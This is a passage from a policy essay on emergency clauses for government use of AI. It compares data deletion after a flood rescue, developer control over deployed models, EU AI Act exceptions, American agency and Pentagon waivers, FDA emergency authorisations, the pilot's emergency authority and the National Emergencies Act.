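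3. **Let the reviewer finish.** The auditor checks the log and a sample of images for misuse. Deleting everything on Friday morning would destroy the evidence.
4. **Delete the data.** This includes backups, screenshots in staff chat groups and any version of the model that someone trained on the flood images. If a coroner needs pictures of a death, the city hands over those pictures and deletes the rest.
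5. **Publish an account.** It gives the request, the permission, the number of people found and missed as far as anyone knows, and the date of deletion. It also records the police request and the reasons for refusing it.

A published account can itself become a precedent, which is a good reason to include the test results and the refusal, so that any city citing the rescue also sees its limits. Data is easiest to delete when a system holds little of it, as with the Apple and Google exposure notification system.

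### Where the developer loses control

Automatic expiry works in this example because the model runs on the developer's servers. If the developer had released the weights publicly, the city could have downloaded them and searched for looters without asking anyone. A licence can forbid this, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the use and go to court, long after the flood. Training the model to refuse such requests gives limited protection, since users can retrain it. The developer can still publish its tests and warnings, which would help users who want to avoid mistakes.

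Customers who run their own copy of a private model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, present a similar problem. A developer could require a new digital key every few days to keep the copy running, but a lost connection might then shut down a hospital's system in a crisis, and a skilled customer might remove the requirement. OpenAI criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, and said its own Pentagon agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use. For secret systems, it may be better to give the log and the power to cancel to an oversight office inside the government. OpenAI's principles similarly call for officials with the authority and expertise to oversee high-risk uses.

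Governments may also override the developer. When Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities could help either side. A developer therefore cannot promise its customers or the public that a closed use will stay closed, and only statutory duties could bind the government.

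A government can also make a model unavailable. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after launching them, to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that about two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. An emergency plan that depends on one model therefore needs a fallback, which may simply be having enough people to watch the cameras.

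Dividing authority between two organisations gives some protection against compulsion. In the Chinese identity system, one agency knows who people are and another knows which agent belongs to which coded identity, so neither can name an agent's owner alone. He and colleagues concede that a state able to compel both agencies can defeat this, but say that doing so would leave a procedural record at each. In the flood example, a government would likewise have to order both the duty manager and the auditor to allow the search for looters, and the log would show the search unless the government could also make them hide it.

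## How regulators can plan: emergency clauses for AI

Legislators can bind governments and armed forces in ways that a developer cannot, but they have to decide how much to allow in a crisis. If the law has no emergency clause, officials will sometimes act anyway, as the Paris police did with their lockdown drones, and nobody will have decided beforehand who must approve the use or what happens to the data. If the clause is too loose, officials can fit ordinary work into it until the exception covers most of what the law was meant to restrict.

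### Live face recognition in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has several emergency clauses. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in policing or in deciding who gets public benefits.

Article 5, *Prohibited AI practices*, has applied since February 2025. It bars police from using real-time remote biometric identification (mostly cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist) in public places. Police may still use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use first.

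In an urgent case police can start without approval:

1. Their country must already have passed a law that opens the exception. Without one, the ban is complete.
2. They must have assessed the system's effect on fundamental rights. Urgency only excuses them from registering it beforehand in an EU database.
3. They start, keeping the use to what the European Commission's *Recital 35* calls "the absolute minimum necessary".
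4. Within 24 hours they request authorisation and explain why they could not have asked earlier.
5. If the court or authority refuses, they stop at once and delete the data and the results.
6. They notify two regulators, who report to the Commission every year. The Commission publishes the combined figures.

Because of the second step, only police forces that have prepared can use this clause. A force that borrows a face recognition system on the night of an attack cannot lawfully rely on the clause.

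The 24-hour limit is weaker than it sounds because it applies to the request, not the decision. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 faces a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000. If police ask for approval after one day and the judge takes three more to refuse, officers may have stopped 20 innocent people by then. National law can and should set a deadline for the judge's decision.

The deletion requirement has gaps too. It does not cover material that police lawfully acquired under another law, according to the explanatory text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. Police could therefore keep ordinary security footage after authorization is refused, and might search it later. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act regulates such searches of recordings separately from live identification, with looser rules.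 Immediate deletion can also destroy evidence that someone wrongly stopped would need to file a complaint. A better rule would require police to seal one copy for the court and delete the rest.

### Using a high-risk system before anyone has assessed it

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must normally show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46* allows a national regulator to let a system into use for a limited period while the assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. If a threat to life is imminent, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before the regulator agrees, provided they request authorisation "during or after the use without undue delay".

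This clause has no 24-hour limit. If the regulator refuses, the authority must stop and discard the system's results, but Article 46 does not mention the input data. If the regulator agrees, it informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

The clause lets a regulator authorise a system before its assessment is finished, but only if the regulator concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. The assessment is supposed to establish whether it does, so in a flood an honest regulator would often have to say that it does not know. The clause would work better if it let the regulator openly accept weaker evidence and attach conditions, as American medical law does.

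These rules have had little practical effect so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The duties for stand-alone systems, including police systems, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The exception in Article 46 still took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally planned, 16 months before the first duties it relaxes. Public authorities can have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. The same amendments banned AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent, but left the police exceptions in Article 5 unchanged.

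### Changing what a system is for

The Act also covers repurposing. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. If a city bought a chatbot to draft letters and then, during a flood, told it to rank emergency calls, that instruction would make the city the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act lists ranking such calls as a high-risk use.

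The city could not complete a conformity assessment that night, so it would have to rely on Article 46, which covers systems that an authority puts into service for their intended purpose. Because the city has just given the chatbot a new purpose, the two articles are probably compatible, but no court has yet confirmed this reading.

Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier must give the new provider enough technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. Improvising officials usually lack this information. However, a supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will presumably put this prohibition in their terms, and a city that ignores it in a flood will then have no right to the list of known failures. Legislators could close the gap by requiring suppliers to disclose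 known dangers in an emergency even to customers who have broken the terms.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the intended purpose of general-purpose AI can be hard to identify. The Act's definition helps somewhat because it covers promotional material as well as instructions. If a company advertises its chatbot for disaster response, that use is therefore part of the intended purpose, regardless of what is in its manual.

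### The exclusion for defence and national security

The Act does not apply to AI used for military, defence or national security purposes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, this holds whether the user is a public or a private body, and whether or not anyone has modified the system. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a system sold for civilian or police work also leaves the Act's scope when someone uses it for one of these purposes. An army that takes over a city's traffic model in a war needs no authorisation under the Act. The Act applies again if the model returns to civilian or police work, even temporarily.

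Terrorism is the difficult case because an attack is both a crime and a threat to national security, and the government usually decides which label to use first. In London, the certificate that gave police the live camera feed was issued on national security grounds. Pingen (2025) reports that, under Commission guidelines, the Act's exclusions should be read narrowly. That helps if a case reaches court, but a case is unlikely to get there if people do not know the technology is being used.

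### Waivers in American agencies

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the White House sets rules for the government's own use of AI. In April 2025 its budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued a memorandum on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for these systems or stop using them. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal.

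An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system. The officer must find, in writing, that following the practice would increase risks overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency has to tell OMB within 30 days, and the officer must reconsider the waiver if conditions change significantly.

The first ground suits an emergency, since a two-week test would itself raise the risk if it left flood victims without help. The second is looser, because an agency can call much of its work critical. Neither ground requires an emergency. The officer works for the agency that wants the system and is responsible for promoting AI there. The waiver needs no outside approval and has no fixed end date. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so it would not have governed the military's use of Claude.

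### Autonomous weapons and "urgent military need"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets rules for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that, on top of the usual weapons review, three senior officials must approve certain systems before development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review for "urgent military need".

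Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. It also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that every weapon that did had received a waiver. Outsiders could not tell whether the waiver had done no harm or had replaced the rule, which is a serious defect in an emergency clause.

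A provision catalogued by AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, at least requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, though part of it can be secret.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes the memorandum's aim to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and war. Yearly reviews can keep the definitions current, but they also give officials a regular chance to loosen the safeguards.

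### How American regulators authorise unproven medicines

Medical regulators have had to deal with emergency repurposing for much longer. In 2004 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a general power to issue emergency use authorisations. They cover unapproved products and also unapproved uses of approved ones, so the same procedure applies to a new vaccine and to an old malaria drug that doctors want to try on a new disease. It works as follows:

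1. The health, defence or homeland security secretary identifies an emergency, or a significant potential for one.
2. The health secretary declares that it justifies emergency authorisations.
3. The FDA considers each product separately. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, the evidence must make it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", the known and potential benefits must outweigh the risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.
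4. The FDA sets conditions. Doctors and patients receive fact sheets, patients generally learn that they can refuse, and the FDA can require records and reports of side effects.
5. The authorisation ends when the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it.

"May be effective" is a much lower standard than ordinary approval, which requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies. To compensate for the weaker evidence, the law imposes conditions and requires continued review.

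On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. The evidence was thin, and many scientists thought the decision was a mistake. The agency revoked the authorisation 79 days later, on 15 June, because a large trial by other researchers had found no benefit and reports of heart problems had accumulated.

In March 2020 the FDA also let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without its review or authorisation, as long as they had checked the tests themselves and told the agency. Many unreliable tests reached the market, and in May the FDA began to require companies to apply for authorisation. Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, two senior officials at the agency, wrote in 2021 that the experience showed the importance of independent authorisation.

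The process can handle software. In June 2020 the FDA authorised a system from CLEW Medical that predicts which intensive care patients are likely to develop respiratory failure. Hospitals used Epic's Deterioration Index, which did a similar job on ordinary wards, without such authorisation.

The weakest part of the design is how authorisations end. An authorisation has no fixed expiry date, and it depends on a different declaration from the one for the public health emergency. The COVID-19 public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the FDA did not revoke the last emergency authorisations for vaccines until August 2025. A company also has less reason to finish the studies for full approval once its product is authorised.

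### The pilot's exception

A short emergency clause in American aviation law lets the pilot in command break any of the general operating rules during an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, "to the extent required to meet that emergency". A pilot with smoke in the cockpit can descend without permission or land at a closed airport. The pilot must send a written report afterward if the FAA asks for one. Airline pilots must report without being asked, within ten days of returning to their home base.

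The clause doesn't list permitted acts, because nobody could write a complete list, and it doesn't require approval beforehand, because there is no time. It still seems to cause little trouble. The pilot is in the same danger as the passengers, radar and recorders show what happened, and the emergency ends when the aircraft lands. Breaking a rule in an emergency also doesn't give the pilot permission to break it again afterward.

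Few of these conditions hold for a police officer watching a camera feed. The officer is safe, a mistake harms the people on camera, and an "emergency" such as a wave of burglaries can last for years. The aviation clause is therefore a good template for acts that take minutes and leave a reliable record, but a poor one for systems that monitor people continuously. One example of a suitable act is a dispatcher using an AI model to translate a call in a language it has not been tested on.

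### Presidents who renew their own emergencies

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to end the practice of leaving emergencies in force for decades. A president who declares an emergency must publish the declaration and name the laws that supply the extra powers. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice, and Congress is meant to consider every six months whether to end it.

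The Act does not define an emergency, and a president can renew one with a page of text. By the end of 2025, about 50 emergencies were in force. The oldest was declared in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage.

Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes were unconstitutional, and since 1985 Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the two-thirds majority to override him. Congress has ended one emergency by such a resolution, the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

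Most of the long-running emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals. Many would probably survive a proper vote, but the yearly deadline does not require one. Reform bills would reverse the default by ending a new emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

### The seven rules compared

| Rule | Who decides | Trigger | First review | End | Data | What becomes public |
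|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: live biometric identification | Police start, a court or independent authority approves | Missing people and certain victims, threats to life, terrorism, listed crimes | Request within 24 hours, no deadline for the decision | At refusal, or as the approval specifies | Deletion after a refusal | Yearly totals |
| EU: unassessed high-risk system | Police or civil protection start, a regulator approves | Exceptional public security reasons or imminent threat to life | Request "without undue delay", then 15 days for objections | At refusal, or after a limited period | After a refusal, results discarded | No public notice required |
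| US: waiver for high-impact AI | The agency's chief AI officer | A practice would raise overall risk or block critical work | Report to OMB within 30 days | No fixed date | No special rule | Agency's list of AI uses should show waived practices |
| US: waiver for autonomous weapons | Deputy Secretary of Defense | "Urgent military need" | No fixed date | No fixed date | No special rule | No public notice required |
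| US: emergency use authorisation | Health secretary, then the FDA for each product | Declared emergency, product "may be effective", no adequate alternative | Periodic FDA review | End of declaration, or revocation | Records and reports of side effects | Authorisation, conditions, revocation |
| US: pilot's emergency authority | The pilot | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action | Report on request, or within ten days of return for airline pilots | When the emergency is over | No special rule | No public notice required |
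| US: National Emergencies Act | The president | An emergency, undefined | Congress, every six months in theory | After a year unless the president renews | No special rule | Declaration and renewals |

### Which features have evidence behind them?

The best-supported lesson is that an expiry date does little if the official who holds the power can renew it alone, as half a century under the National Emergencies Act has shown. The history of sunset clauses shows that even a parliament's votes to renew can become routine.

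The case for independent review of each product before use is also fairly good. With antibody tests, the same agency tried a loose approach and then, weeks later in the same epidemic, a strict one, and its own officials concluded that the first had failed. The hydroxychloroquine case shows that a regulator can reverse a poor decision quickly if someone is collecting better evidence. Each of these lessons rests on a single episode, though, and policing lacks medicine's advantage of clinical trials, which can show whether a drug works.

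The American phone records programme offers some support for publication, since Congress ended it within two years of its exposure. Exceptions made under the Pentagon's waiver are not published, so outsiders cannot even count them.

The rest is mostly plausible reasoning. There is no published record of how the EU's 24-hour limit, deletion rule and 15 days for objections work in practice, though all three sound sensible. Congress has twice lengthened an older deadline of this kind. The 1978 American surveillance law let the attorney general approve an urgent wiretap and apply to the court within 24 hours, which became 72 hours in December 2001 and seven days in 2008. The pilot's exception has existed alongside a very good safety record, but so have a great many other rules, so it is unclear how much the exception contributed.

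The Commission could begin to fill the gap with its yearly reports on biometric identification. The Act already requires figures on how many authorisation requests courts and authorities decided, and the results. If the reports also showed how many uses began before approval, how long each decision took and how often requests were refused, researchers could see within a few years whether urgent use was staying rare.

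A legislature that wanted to use the best-supported features now could let officials start a listed use of AI immediately, require an outside body to decide on it within two days, and end the permission automatically if that body missed the deadline. Renewal would require a different body's consent and new evidence that the system worked. The two-day figure is a guess that lawmakers should check after the first few emergencies.

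### Does writing the rule invite the use?

Civil liberties groups object strongly to all such clauses, arguing that a rule written in advance can legitimise uses that would otherwise never occur. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on real-time biometric surveillance in public, as Biometric Update reports, but gave it up in negotiations that December. During the debate over the Act, the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged members to resist the exceptions and warned that police face recognition would otherwise "effectively become the rule and not the exception", as quoted by Biometric Update.

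This fear is easy to understand, because police who want to use the urgent procedure must own a system, assess it and train staff before the emergency. Once they have paid for all that, leaving the system idle between terrorist attacks looks like a waste, and someone will suggest using it for the other crimes on the list.

Defenders of emergency clauses reply that officials improvise anyway. No statute authorized the Dallas police to kill with a robot, and the Shin Bet was tracing infections months before Israel's parliament passed a law on it. A clause would not have caused these uses, but it could have limited them from the first day. Gross's alternative, to leave the act illegal and have officials ask the public for forgiveness, depends on officials admitting what they did.

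Each argument is right for a different kind of tool. Live face recognition across a city needs cameras, software, a watchlist and trained operators. If the law bans it completely, police will probably not build it, so they won't have it to improvise with in a crisis. The objection therefore holds for such systems unless the benefit is large and well proven. But officials already have general-purpose language models and can repurpose them in a minute. A ban on emergency uses would not remove these models, so a narrow clause with a log and a deadline is likely to reduce harm.

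Europe may eventually test the first half of this. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, notes that member states can restrict biometric identification further or ban it. If some countries allow live face recognition under the exception and others refuse, researchers can compare how often police use it and check whether police in the countries that refused still do without it when an attack happens.
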